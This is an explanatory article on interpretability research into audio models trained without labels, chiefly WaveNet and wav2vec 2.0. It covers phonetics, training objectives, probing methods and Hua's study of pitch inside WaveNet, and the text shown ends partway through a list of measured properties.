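# Interpreting large audio models trained without labels: WaveNet, wav2vec 2.0 and their successors

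## Sound, learning without labels, and ways of reading a network

WaveNet and wav2vec 2.0 are neural networks that learned about sound from recordings alone, or almost alone. Google DeepMind published WaveNet in 2016 as a generator of speech and music, and Facebook AI published wav2vec 2.0 in 2020 as a first stage for speech recognisers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. For these two networks, the target comes from the audio itself. No one gives either network a list of vowels or consonants, yet researchers find that some of the numbers the networks compute rise and fall with particular speech sounds. Interpretability research tries to establish what these numbers correspond to and how the network uses them.

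The acoustics and phonetics that this requires fit into one spoken syllable, "ba".

### The syllable "ba"

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. A microphone turns the pressure into an electric signal, and a computer measures that signal at regular intervals. The measurements are called samples, and the list of them is the waveform. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 16,000 samples a second as a common rate for microphone speech, with each sample often stored as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. At that rate, a "ba" that lasts 300 milliseconds is a list of 4,800 numbers. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so the waveform captures nothing above 8,000 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), which loses only a little of the speech signal.

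To say "ba", a speaker closes both lips and then opens them. The University of Illinois' *Spectrogram Reading Lecture 9* divides this type of consonant, called a stop, into several events: the closure, a transient of about 1 millisecond as the closure breaks, about 10 milliseconds of friction noise, in some stops another 50 milliseconds of breath (aspiration), and then the glide into the vowel. At 16,000 samples per second, the transient lasts about 16 samples and the friction about 160. A plot of the waveform shows near silence, a small burst, and then the large, regular peaks of the vowel.

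Those peaks come from the vocal folds, two small folds of muscle in the larynx that open and close as air passes. The rate at which they open and close is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a vowel whose wave repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, which is an F0 of 258 Hz. At 16,000 samples a second, each repetition takes about 62 samples.

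Other properties are hard to see in a waveform but easy to see in a spectrogram. Any complex wave is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a spectrum gives the strength of each. A spectrogram shows the spectra of short successive windows side by side, with time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker shading for more energy, usually on a logarithmic scale. The formula is in Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT*. The F0 of "ba" appears in a spectrogram as a comb of horizontal lines, as Aalto University describes it. Speech engineers often use a coarser version with about 80 frequency bands spaced on the mel scale, which compresses high frequencies roughly as human hearing does.

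A few broad dark bands, called formants, lie over the comb. They appear because the throat and mouth resonate at certain frequencies and strengthen the parts of the comb near them. Moving the tongue shifts the formants and changes the vowel, while tightening the vocal folds shifts the comb and changes the pitch, so a singer can hold the "a" of "ba" steady through a whole tune. In the textbook's recording of the vowel in "had", the spectrum's main peaks are near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz.

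When the lips open, the formants move fast. According to USC's *Consonants and Formant Transitions*, the first formant rises after the release of any stop, while the paths of the second and third depend on the neighbouring vowel and on whether the lips, the tongue tip or the body of the tongue made the closure. As a rule of thumb, according to the popular guide *Phonetics and Spectrograms* from Dummies, a second formant that starts low and rises suggests that the lips made the closure. So part of the evidence for the [b] in "ba" is in the vowel. This overlap of neighbouring sounds, which phoneticians call coarticulation, makes it hard to say which numbers in a network belong to which sound.

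The square brackets in [b] mark a phone, a speech sound as a speaker pronounces it. "Pa" begins with another phone, [p]. The lips move the same way in both, but the voice starts at a different time. Arthur Abramson and Leigh Lisker introduced a measure of this timing, voice onset time, in 1964 at Haskins Laboratories, a speech research institute. The institute's *Legacy* pages define it as the interval between the release of the closure and the start of vocal fold vibration. Haskins reports that Abramson and Lisker then built artificial syllables with three steady formants for the [a], formant movements that imitated a lip release, and voice onsets anywhere from 150 milliseconds before the release to 150 after. Voice onset time varies continuously, but listeners don't hear a continuous change. For the similar pair "t" and "d", Hanover College describes how listeners hear one consonant across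 a range of sounds and then, at a certain point, the other.

A phoneme is the category on one side of such a boundary, a class of phones that a language treats as one sound for telling words apart. English speakers hear many physically different syllables as "ba". Phonological features are the properties that sort phones into groups. For example, [b] is a voiced stop made with the lips, where "voiced" means that the vocal folds vibrate. Without the voicing, it becomes [p]. If the closure moves from the lips to the ridge behind the teeth, it becomes [d], and if air flows out through the nose, it becomes [m]. Linguists described these features long before these networks existed, so researchers can test whether a network arranges its internal numbers along similar lines.

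### Training without labels

In supervised training, people supply the target. A speech recogniser such as Whisper learns from audio paired with transcripts, so it would receive the recording of "ba" with its spelling. Self-supervised training makes its target from the recording itself. It is one branch of unsupervised learning. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, a review by Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), gives k-means clustering as an example of a method that is unsupervised but not self-supervised, because it sorts data into groups and has no target to predict. For the models discussed here, "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" mean the same thing.

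Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a network to predict the next sample of a waveform from the samples before it. The network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values, and training raises the probability of the value that did come next; over a whole recording the quantity to maximise is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

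To generate sound, the program draws a value from these probabilities, adds it to the waveform and repeats.

In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid parts of the recording instead. Their network first condenses the waveform into one vector (a list of numbers) about every 20 milliseconds, and a masking step blanks out roughly half of these vectors. For each blank, the network has to pick the true content from among 100 decoys taken from other hidden moments of the same recording. The hidden stretches average 299 milliseconds, long enough to cover a whole syllable such as "ba".

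Mohamed and colleagues call the first kind of task generative and the second contrastive. Their third category, predictive, includes HuBERT and WavLM, two later models built much like wav2vec 2.0 but trained to predict cluster labels computed automatically from the audio. They also say that a good training task must be too hard to solve by shortcuts. By that standard, next-sample prediction looks weak. Adjacent samples of a vowel lie close together, so a network can score well most of the time by continuing the curve, without any information about syllables. That shortcut is much less useful for filling in 300 missing milliseconds. On these grounds, one would expect wav2vec 2.0 to learn more phonetics than WaveNet, but this argument alone doesn't show that it does.

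"Without labels" needs some qualification for both models. The WaveNet that produced free-form speech received the identity of the speaker, one of 109, as an extra input. The text-to-speech versions received linguistic features from the text, and some also received F0 (pitch) values, so finding pitch inside those would be no discovery. Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 in a second round of training, for which they added an output layer and used transcripts. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on the easier test set. The fine-tuned networks are no longer label-free, but they circulate under the same name. Many people obtain the model through Hugging Face, whose *Wav2Vec2* documentation mentions training by connectionist temporal classification, which requires transcripts.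 That is true only of the fine-tuned versions.

### Layers, units and representations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes new lists on. The list, or vector, that a layer produces for one moment of sound is its representation of that moment. The numbers in the vector are activations, and each position in it is a unit, or neuron. A frame is the stretch of sound that one vector corresponds to.

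The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 main layers with 768 units each. A 300-millisecond "ba" starts as 4,800 samples and fills 15 frames. These layers therefore produce 15 × 768 × 12, or 138,240, activations for the syllable, none of them labeled with what it represents.

A frame's vector can also contain information about sound outside that frame. The receptive field of an activation is the stretch of input that can affect it. In wav2vec 2.0 this is 25 milliseconds in the opening layers but the entire recording in the main layers, so the vector for the silent closure of "ba" may already contain information about the vowel. In the free-speech WaveNet it was about 300 milliseconds, all of it in the past. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, handled coarticulation by cutting each phone into thirds and averaging the frames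 of the middle third, which leaves only one frame if the [b] of "ba" lasts 60 milliseconds.

### Ways of reading a layer

The most common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a known property from a network's representations. To test whether a layer encodes voicing, for example, a researcher labels frames from [b], [p] and many other phones as voiced or voiceless, runs the recordings through the frozen network, trains a simple classifier on that layer's vectors, and tests it on held-out frames. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, points out that the score depends on the type of classifier, the data and the choice of comparison as well as on the network. Probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy figure means little without a control. Probes are also limited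 to the properties that researchers choose to test.

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of vectors as wholes. Let $X$ be the layer's vectors for a few thousand frames and $Y$ some other description of the same frames, such as their spectrogram values. The method looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in $X$ and a weighted sum of the numbers in $Y$ that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

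$$(v_1,w_1)=\arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\;w^\top Y).$$

It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as dimensions in the smaller set of vectors. The similarity is the average of the correlations, with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues used a weighted average that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) applied the same measure to several models and checked whether layers with high scores did better on practical tasks.

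Pasad and colleagues preferred canonical correlation partly because it avoids the design choices involved in training a classifier. That advantage shrinks when $Y$ is a set of phoneme labels, as in *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (2024). Correlating vectors with category labels is mathematically the same as linear discriminant analysis, a classification method, so in that case the measure is closely related to a linear probe. Like a probe, it can also overfit the sample, so the 2024 study computed its scores on held-out data. Canonical correlation also compares only weighted sums, and *A Quantitative Approach to Understand Self-Supervised Models as Cross-lingual Feature Extractors* (2023) argues that it has limited ability to capture complex nonlinear relationships.

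Another approach is to find the sound that most activates a single unit, either by searching recordings or by synthesizing one. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), a blog post on wav2vec 2.0, takes the second route. It starts with random frequencies and adjusts them step by step to raise the chosen unit's activation at one moment while keeping its neighbours' activations low. Sounds made for the early main layers came out "faintly speech-like", and the author wondered whether they represented phonemes or parts of phonemes, but this was one person's impression, not a measurement. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require a list of properties in advance.

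Single units may be the wrong thing to examine, though, since one unit can respond to several unrelated sounds and one property can be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a frame from "ba" would split into, say, one direction for voicing and one for the lips. The directions are unlabeled, so a person or another program still has to work out what each one responds to.

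All of these methods observe the network without changing it. In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations, runs the rest of the network, and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher could remove voicing from the activations for the frames of "ba" and check whether a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 now writes "pa", or whether the network before fine-tuning gets worse at recognising hidden stretches.

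A network may never use information that a researcher can read out of it. Voicing, like everything else in the representation of "ba", came from the waveform, and it may survive through twelve layers merely because no layer removed it. A strong enough classifier could recover it directly from the 4,800 samples. A good score from a simple probe shows that the property has become easy to extract at that layer, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov reports experiments on text models with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged activations in the direction indicated by a probe for grammatical number, and the model did better on sentences that tested subject–verb agreement, so it apparently used what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech, and found that erasing a property that probes could read very well did not always do much damage.

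An intervention can push the activations into a state that no real recording would produce, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to voicing. Researchers therefore compare the edit with a random one of the same size, and look for a specific change, such as a [b] turning into a [p], rather than a general loss of performance.

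## Reasons for studying models trained without labels, and what makes it hard

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that studies how a network's internal computations let it handle a whole class of inputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), the vast majority of this work has been on three model families: convolutional networks for images, and text models of the BERT and GPT types. The review says it is unclear how far these findings carry over to other models. It suggests that researchers may need to study a wider range, partly because Sharkey and colleagues expect future leading systems to handle several kinds of input by default. However, the neglected architectures it names are also image and text models, so it supports work on audio only by extension, and it gives no special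 reason to prefer audio models trained without labels.

The argument for preferring to study audio models trained without labels has five premises: that the categories inside such a model come from sound alone, that one explanation can apply to many systems, that phonetics can be used to check the findings, that a surprising finding can lead to a testable mechanism, and that understanding a system that processes audio requires understanding what its audio component passes to the rest of the system. Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true.

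### Categories that nobody supplied

If a researcher finds a direction in wav2vec 2.0 that separates [b] from [p], the network must have learned the distinction from sound, because it was trained without labels for voicing. The same finding would mean little in a classifier trained on phone labels, since its training required it to tell the two sounds apart. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) make a version of this argument for networks that generate about a second of speech from random numbers. They argue that because these networks have no final classification task, researchers can use them to study how meaningful representations self-organise.

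Probing a model trained without labels reintroduces labels, because the probe is trained on them. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can only find concepts that the researcher was already looking for. The network might group frames by some other property, such as how abruptly the energy rises, and a voicing probe could still separate the voiced frames from the unvoiced ones. Training without labels therefore means that the model learned the information from sound, but the category may still have come from the probe.

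Training without labels also leaves much room for human choices. The designers of wav2vec 2.0 took the decoys from the same recording as the right answer, so the speaker's identity, which they all share, helps little in choosing between them, while the identity of the speech sound helps a lot. They also passed the targets through a module that replaces each vector with a code from a finite inventory, and *Rough experiments in feature audiation* mentions an extra training objective that encourages a diverse set of codes. The designers thus set up the task to favour roughly the kind of discrete, speaker-independent categories that might turn up inside wav2vec 2.0, though they never specified [b] or [p].

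Another problem for the premise is that models trained with labels also learn phoneme-like features. EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, listened to the sounds that most activated individual units of Whisper, which was trained on transcripts, and heard phonemes in many of them. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and on HuBERT, a relative of wav2vec 2.0 that is also trained without labels. They named features after the phonemes they mostly responded to. At the last layer, at least one active feature was named after the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because about fifty features are active at a time, but it is equally lenient for both models.

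Transcripts contain spelling rather than phonemes, so it seems Whisper also had to learn speech sounds largely from audio. If transcripts determine so little about a model's internal categories, there is less advantage in studying a model trained without them.

The two models may still differ in how they organize what they learned. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as a match if they were active on mostly the same stretches of sound. At the last layer, only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a match in Whisper, while 3,164 had a match in a second autoencoder trained on the same HuBERT layer from a different random start. HuBERT and Whisper also differ in their training recordings and design, so labels may not be the cause. Isolating the effect of labels would require training the same architecture on the same recordings, with and without transcripts.

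### One network under many systems

Facebook built wav2vec 2.0 as a first stage for other systems, so an explanation of it could in principle serve all of them. New systems still build on wav2vec 2.0, which makes such an explanation more valuable. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition system from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that covers more than 1,600 languages. Its encoder (the part that turns sound into representations) was trained with the wav2vec 2.0 method on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. The largest encoder has about 6.5 billion weights. One recogniser adds a single output layer to the encoder, and another adds a text decoder with 1.2 billion weights. A variant of the second can transcribe a language absent from its training after seeing a few transcribed examples, and the team adapted the same design to translate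 speech.

Wav2vec 2.0 is also competitive with Whisper large-v3. On a benchmark of 81 languages, its largest version with a text decoder got 5.6% of characters wrong on average, against 22.6% for Whisper. On eight languages with a lot of training data, Whisper did slightly better, at 2.0% against 2.4%. Five years after wav2vec 2.0 appeared, Keren and colleagues still call it one of the most prominent and effective methods of its kind.

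However, Meta reused the training method, not the 2020 weights. The largest new encoder has 128 layers, compared with 12 in the small wav2vec 2.0. A finding about the old network applies to the new one only if networks trained the same way end up with similar features. Interpretability researchers call the general form of this idea the universality hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues treat it as unsettled.

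Fine-tuning makes it harder to apply findings about a pre-trained encoder to the models built from it. To build the simpler recogniser, Keren and colleagues updated the entire network on transcribed speech for 200,000 steps, so findings about the pre-trained encoder may no longer hold. Grósz, Getman and colleagues wrote that researchers understood very little about what fine-tuning does to such models. Meta's fine-tuning used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a tenth of that in pre-training, and a fifth as many steps, which suggests that much of the earlier structure survives. Researchers can check by running the same probe or intervention on the network before and after fine-tuning. An explanation of the pre-trained encoder may not fully carry over, but it gives them a list of things to check in each descendant, which takes less work than starting over.

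Aparin and colleagues list wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM as milestones whose internal representations are used for speech recognition, speaker verification, translation and audio generation. For language models that take speech as input, however, they name two other kinds of feature extractor: Whisper's encoder and neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound into short codes and reconstruct it. Unlike the codecs, Whisper's encoder learns from transcripts, so this newest use relies partly on a supervised model.

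WaveNet has fewer direct successors. It generates sound one sample at a time, which means 16,000 steps for a second of speech. In 2018, Hua's *Do WaveNets Dream of Acoustic Waves?* cited several new synthesisers derived from WaveNet, but also said that the amount of computation it needs limits its applications. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Aparin and colleagues credit large-scale speech synthesis to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and do not mention WaveNet. They cite AudioLM (2023), which generates audio as a language model generates text, by predicting the next code in a sequence. This is only indirect evidence that newer designs have displaced WaveNet, and some product may well still use one. But WaveNet's central idea, predicting the next piece of sound from the pieces before it, is still in use with codes in place of samples. Explaining a particular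 WaveNet is therefore mostly interesting for what it shows about that kind of training.

### Phonetics as an outside check

When an image network produces a strange intermediate feature, it is often hard to say what the feature should have been. Beguš and Zhou argue that speech is better suited to interpretation, because linguists have long described its categories and the rules that govern them.

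Their first example is that English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] of "pit" but not after the [p] of "spit". A linguist can write that rule down before examining the network, then test whether the network's [p] changes when an [s] comes before it. A harder example is reduplication, where a language changes a word's meaning by copying part of it, so that "para" becomes "papara". A network can't learn this by memorising one prefix, because the prefix is "pa" for "para", "ta" for "tara" and "mu" for "mura", so it has to copy part of the word. In the formal theory of grammars, copying requires more computational power than most sound rules do, so linguistics provides tests of known and increasing difficulty.

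Beguš and Zhou add that researchers can compare a network with children learning to speak, with adults in experiments, or with recordings of brain activity. Aparin and colleagues have since made the comparison with brain activity, using recordings from 19 people listening to audiobooks. Some features of both HuBERT and Whisper correlated with the signal at the one electrode they examined, and many of those features responded mainly to particular vowels. Because Whisper was trained with labels and HuBERT without them, the correlation can't be attributed to learning without labels.

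Phonetics, however, describes human speakers and listeners, and a network may process speech differently. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by skin texture more than by shape. A speech network could likewise fill in hidden stretches of audio using regularities that no phonetician has named. It would then do badly on a phonetic test despite having learned a lot of structure, so a poor result is weak evidence that a network has learned little.

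A successful match can also be weak evidence, because a layer that only reproduced the spectrogram would pass a test for voicing. Researchers can check for this by comparing the network's score with the spectrogram's. Beguš and Zhou's harder examples are more informative because no single slice of a spectrogram shows that one syllable is a copy of another.

### From a surprising finding to a mechanism

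Some findings are valuable because nobody would have thought to look for them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards.

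Hua reports that some activations in WaveNet follow pitch, although the network was trained only to predict the next audio sample. One possible explanation is that a vowel's waveform repeats, so a network that tracks the period can look back one repetition to get a good estimate of what comes next. An experiment could test this by disturbing the pitch-related activations. If this explanation is right, predictions should get worse for vowels but stay about the same for the hiss of [s], which has no period.

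Sharkey and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, which they call microscope AI, in which researchers train a network on data and then interpret the network to learn something new about the data. In one of their examples, researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to leading grandmasters. In another, interpreting an image network revealed previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell makes. The equivalent in speech would be a regularity that helps predict hidden sound and that phoneticians have no name for. None of the examples they describe involves sound. They also warn that few scientists have the necessary skills in all three of machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

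Interpreting these models assumes that the network contains something a person can recognise. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, reports that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons in one image classifier quite well. He also says that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari games, seem largely not to learn meaningful features, and he lists when and why such features form as an open question. Audio networks may not resemble the image classifier. Hua could read pitch from many units taken together but found no evidence that individual units had interpretable meanings. EllenaR found no features worth listening to in the first two of the four encoder layers of the smallest Whisper model.

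But a null result of this kind is ambiguous. EllenaR guesses that the early layers respond to frequency patterns, which a person wouldn't recognise by ear. If so, the features exist and the method missed them. So researchers have no general guarantee that this premise holds, and they take a risk by assuming it for each network and layer.

### Systems that hear

EllenaR's reason for studying Whisper is AI safety. In a system that takes in images or audio as well as text, one part encodes the input and a second part does the more demanding computation, where any dangerous reasoning would take place. EllenaR argues that if researchers can't interpret the encoded input, they probably can't interpret what the second part does with it.

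One reply is that any danger lies in the later part. Most work on AI safety concerns language models, which researchers can test with text alone. In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called Whisper far from the systems that push the frontier of capability. He meant to ease a worry that interpretability work might help people build more dangerous systems, but the same distance makes Whisper a less urgent object of study. The safety case for audio also gets little support from interpretability's record elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has so far produced few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world.

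Recent work on language models with audio input strengthens EllenaR's argument. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, which these models represent internally but underuse in their answers. Testing a model with a typed transcript would miss this failure, because the transcript leaves out the prosody. The paper argues that researchers have to follow the audio path, the language model and the final decision together.

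*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the interpretability of speech language models as underexplored compared with that of text models. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that work on speech and audio still relies heavily on observation, while work on text has moved on to intervention. The safety premise is therefore a decent reason to study hearing systems from end to end, but it gives little reason to favour encoders trained without labels, since some of these systems use Whisper's encoder, which was trained with labels.

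### No tokens, slow listening and 51 million numbers a second

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A researcher can print the tokens that activate a unit and see at a glance, for example, that they are all names of foods, or replace one token without changing the rest of the sentence. *Represented but Ignored* lists three groups of tools that researchers developed on text-only models. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Sparse-feature attribution estimates how much each direction from a sparse autoencoder contributes to the output.

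*Beyond Transcription* (2025) adapts techniques of this kind to speech recognisers and finds acoustic, semantic and contextual information inside them. Recognisers output text, so a logit lens can express their internal states as words. The techniques transfer least well to models trained without labels, which don't output words. WaveNet produces probabilities for 256 amplitude values, and wav2vec 2.0 has only unnamed codes before fine-tuning.

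Swapping one sound for another is also harder than swapping tokens. If a researcher cuts the [s] out of a recording of "spit", the remaining [p] lacks the puff of air it would have in "pit", so the edited recording differs from a real "pit" in more than one way. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion* avoids this problem by replacing the whole recording with silence and then restoring activations from the original run, layer by layer or position by position. This locates where the audio affects the answer. But silence removes the speaker, the words and the background noise all at once, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

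Sounds also take longer to review than images, because a person can scan a page of thirty small pictures in seconds but has to play thirty sounds one at a time. *Sonification* (2021), a University of Maryland project page, says that researchers understand audio networks less well than image networks because the inputs are not visual. Converting the sounds to spectrograms doesn't fully solve the problem. In a user study, *AudioMNIST* (2018) found that people interpreted explanations of a classifier's decisions more easily when they heard them than when they saw them as heatmaps. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) also produces audible explanations, by training a second network to pick out the parts of the sound on which a classifier's decision depends.

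The small wav2vec 2.0 has 12 × 768 = 9,216 units in its main layers, so listening to ten two-second clips for each unit would take 51 hours. Ten clips are not enough if they all come from the top of the unit's activation range. EllenaR found units in Whisper that seemed to respond to a single sound at their strongest activations but responded to several when the clips also covered weaker ones. Listening to ten clips at each of four activation levels would take about 205 hours for this one fairly small network.

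Automatic labelling works for some sounds. Aparin and colleagues spliced together the frames on which a feature was active, ran an audio captioning program on the result, and used a language model to merge the captions. This gave useful labels for features that responded to sounds such as ringing alarms and birdsong, but a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". They attribute this to the captioning program's training, which was mainly on music and general sounds. A program better at distinguishing speech sounds might do better, but training it would probably require phonetic labels, which would reintroduce human categories.

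The quantity of data is a further obstacle. For a full second of sound, the multiplication that gave 138,240 activations for "ba" yields these totals:

| Network | Layers | Units per layer | Vectors per second | Activations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet as trained by Hua | 50 | 64 | 16,000 | 51,200,000 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base (the smaller version) | 12 | 768 | 50 | 460,800 |
| Omnilingual ASR, smallest encoder | 24 | 1,024 | 50 | 1,228,800 |
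| Omnilingual ASR, largest encoder | 128 | 2,048 | 50 | 13,107,200 |

Hua's WaveNet is small by current standards, but it runs 16,000 steps for each second of audio. It therefore produces 111 times as many activations per second of audio as wav2vec 2.0 Base, and about four times as many as an encoder with 6.5 billion weights. At four bytes per number, the activations for one hour of speech would take up about 737 gigabytes for the WaveNet and 6.6 gigabytes for wav2vec 2.0 Base. A text model with 12 layers of 768 units, reading a transcript at three words a second with one token per word, would produce fewer than 28,000 activations per second.

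Much of the WaveNet data is repetitive, because little changes in a sixteen-thousandth of a second. A researcher could keep only every hundredth vector and still follow the pitch. But the transient at the release of a [b] lasts only about 16 samples, so the researcher would miss it about five times out of six.

Hua first tried methods that others had used on text networks, looking for recurring patterns in the activations without deciding in advance what they should mean, but reports that the volume of data made this difficult. He then measured pitch, energy and other known properties of the recordings, and tested how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations could reproduce them. This made the problem manageable, but limited the search to properties that speech engineers had already defined.

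## What one study found inside WaveNet

The information Hua could read from a WaveNet layer depends on how much sound reaches that layer and what arithmetic the layer does with it. Both are simple enough to work out by hand from the architecture.

### From 256 levels to the next sample

WaveNet treats the next sample as a choice among fixed options. Recordings usually store samples as 16-bit whole numbers, so the network would need to output 65,536 probabilities at every step. Van den Oord and colleagues cut this to 256 with a formula from a telephone standard, known as μ-law. For a sample $x$ between −1 and 1, it is

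$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256},$$

and the network's levels divide the range of $f$ into 256 steps. The logarithm gives quiet sounds more than their share of the steps. A sample at 1% of the maximum amplitude lands 23% of the way up the scale, and one at 10% lands 59% of the way up. Speech that had gone through this rounding still sounded very similar to the original.

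At the output, a function called softmax turns 256 numbers into 256 probabilities that add up to 1. This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the network can give high probability to two separate levels and almost none to the levels between them.

The layers in between are dilated causal convolutions. Each one combines the vectors for two moments, the present one and one that lies $k$ samples back:

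$$y[t]=W_0\,x[t]+W_1\,x[t-k].$$

The weights $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the same for every $t$. The layer is "causal", meaning that it never uses later samples. The gap $k$, called the dilation, is 1 in the first layer and doubles with each layer up to 512, then starts again at 1. Each cycle of ten layers is a block.

Doubling the gap makes the receptive field grow fast. A unit in layer 1 depends on 2 samples. Layer 2 combines two such results that lie two samples apart, so it covers 4 samples. Layer 3 covers 8, and layer 10 covers 1,024. Ten layers without dilation would cover 11. Each further block adds 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 samples. Hua's network has five blocks, which gives 5 × 1,023 + 1 = 5,116 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 320 milliseconds, slightly longer than the "ba" described earlier.

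| Layer | Dilation (samples) | Receptive field (samples) | Receptive field (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 64 | 128 | 8 |
| 8 | 128 | 256 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 15 | 16 | 1,055 | 66 |
| 17 | 64 | 1,151 | 72 |
| 20 | 512 | 2,047 | 128 |
| 50 | 512 | 5,116 | 320 |

A layer actually runs two convolutions side by side, a filter and a gate, and multiplies the results unit by unit:

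$$z=\tanh(W_f * x)\odot\sigma(W_g * x).$$

Here $*$ stands for convolution and $\odot$ for multiplication. The tanh function squeezes the filter's result into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the gate's result into the range from 0 to 1. If a unit's filter term is 1, its tanh is 0.76. The unit's output is then 0.73 if the gate term is 3, and 0.04 if the gate term is −3. The gate can thus switch the filter's signal on or off. In early experiments, van den Oord and colleagues found that this gating worked much better for audio than the simpler function common in image networks.

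The layer then adds $z$ to its own input and passes the sum to the next layer. Because of this residual connection, whatever an early layer computes stays in the later layers unless one of them cancels it. A property that a probe finds in layer 30 may have been there since layer 8. Each layer also sends its result straight to the output stage through a skip connection. The output stage adds up the results from all the layers and turns the sum into the 256 probabilities, so a layer can affect the prediction even if no later layer uses its result.

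### What the 2016 model produced without text

In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues trained a single WaveNet on 44 hours of English speech. Given only the speaker's identity, it produced made-up but language-like words, joined smoothly and with realistic intonation. In a DeepMind post, the researchers call this "a kind of babbling", with some real words mixed in. The network also reproduced breathing, mouth noises, and the acoustics and quality of the recordings. Its receptive field covered only the last two or three phonemes, which partly explains why the babble never formed sentences.

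The babble alone shows that the pitch of the preceding samples influences the next one, since otherwise the voice would wobble at random. But this doesn't require a number inside the network that rises with pitch. The receptive field includes the last few periods of the wave, and the network might continue them without computing their rate.

WaveNet may well track the current pitch, but its text-to-speech versions show that it can't track pitch across a whole sentence on its own. Versions that received linguistic features but no F0 sometimes stressed the wrong words. Van den Oord and colleagues suggest that the receptive field of 240 milliseconds was too short to capture a sentence's pitch movements. Versions that also received F0 from a separate model did not have this problem.

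Two other results in the paper give indirect evidence about WaveNet's internal representations. WaveNet predicted held-out data better when trained on many speakers than on one, so van den Oord and colleagues infer that it uses a shared internal representation for different speakers. They also adapted WaveNet to recognise phones on TIMIT, a small set of labelled recordings. The adapted network got 18.8% of phones wrong, which they believed was the best score from raw audio at the time, and it generalised better when it was trained to predict the next sample as well as the phone. So predicting samples and classifying phones seem to benefit from some of the same computations. However, this network was trained with phone labels, so the result doesn't establish what a WaveNet learns without them, and nobody had yet examined the activations.

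### Hua's networks and measurements

Hua trained four WaveNets, each on the speech of one person, using two men and two women from the CMU Arctic database of read sentences. Each network learned from 1,052 sentences, about an hour of speech. The networks received no text, F0 or speaker identity, so their training was closer to label-free than the babbling network's.

Hua then ran 80 new sentences per speaker through the finished network and stored the activations of all 50 layers. Sixty sentences served to fit the regressions and the other twenty to test them. For a property such as F0, the regression estimates its value at each moment as

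$$\hat f_t = w\cdot a_t + b,$$

where $a_t$ is the vector of 64 activations in one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are the 65 numbers to fit. Sixty sentences contain more than three million samples, so a regression this small has little room to memorise them. It is also a weak tool, which is an advantage here. Hua chose it because multiplying by weights and adding is what the network's own layers do, so a property that the regression can read is in a form that the next layer could read too.

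Hua measured four kinds of property:

- the waveform itself, both the current sample and the next one;
- the logarithm of F0, from a pitch tracker that Hua had published earlier;
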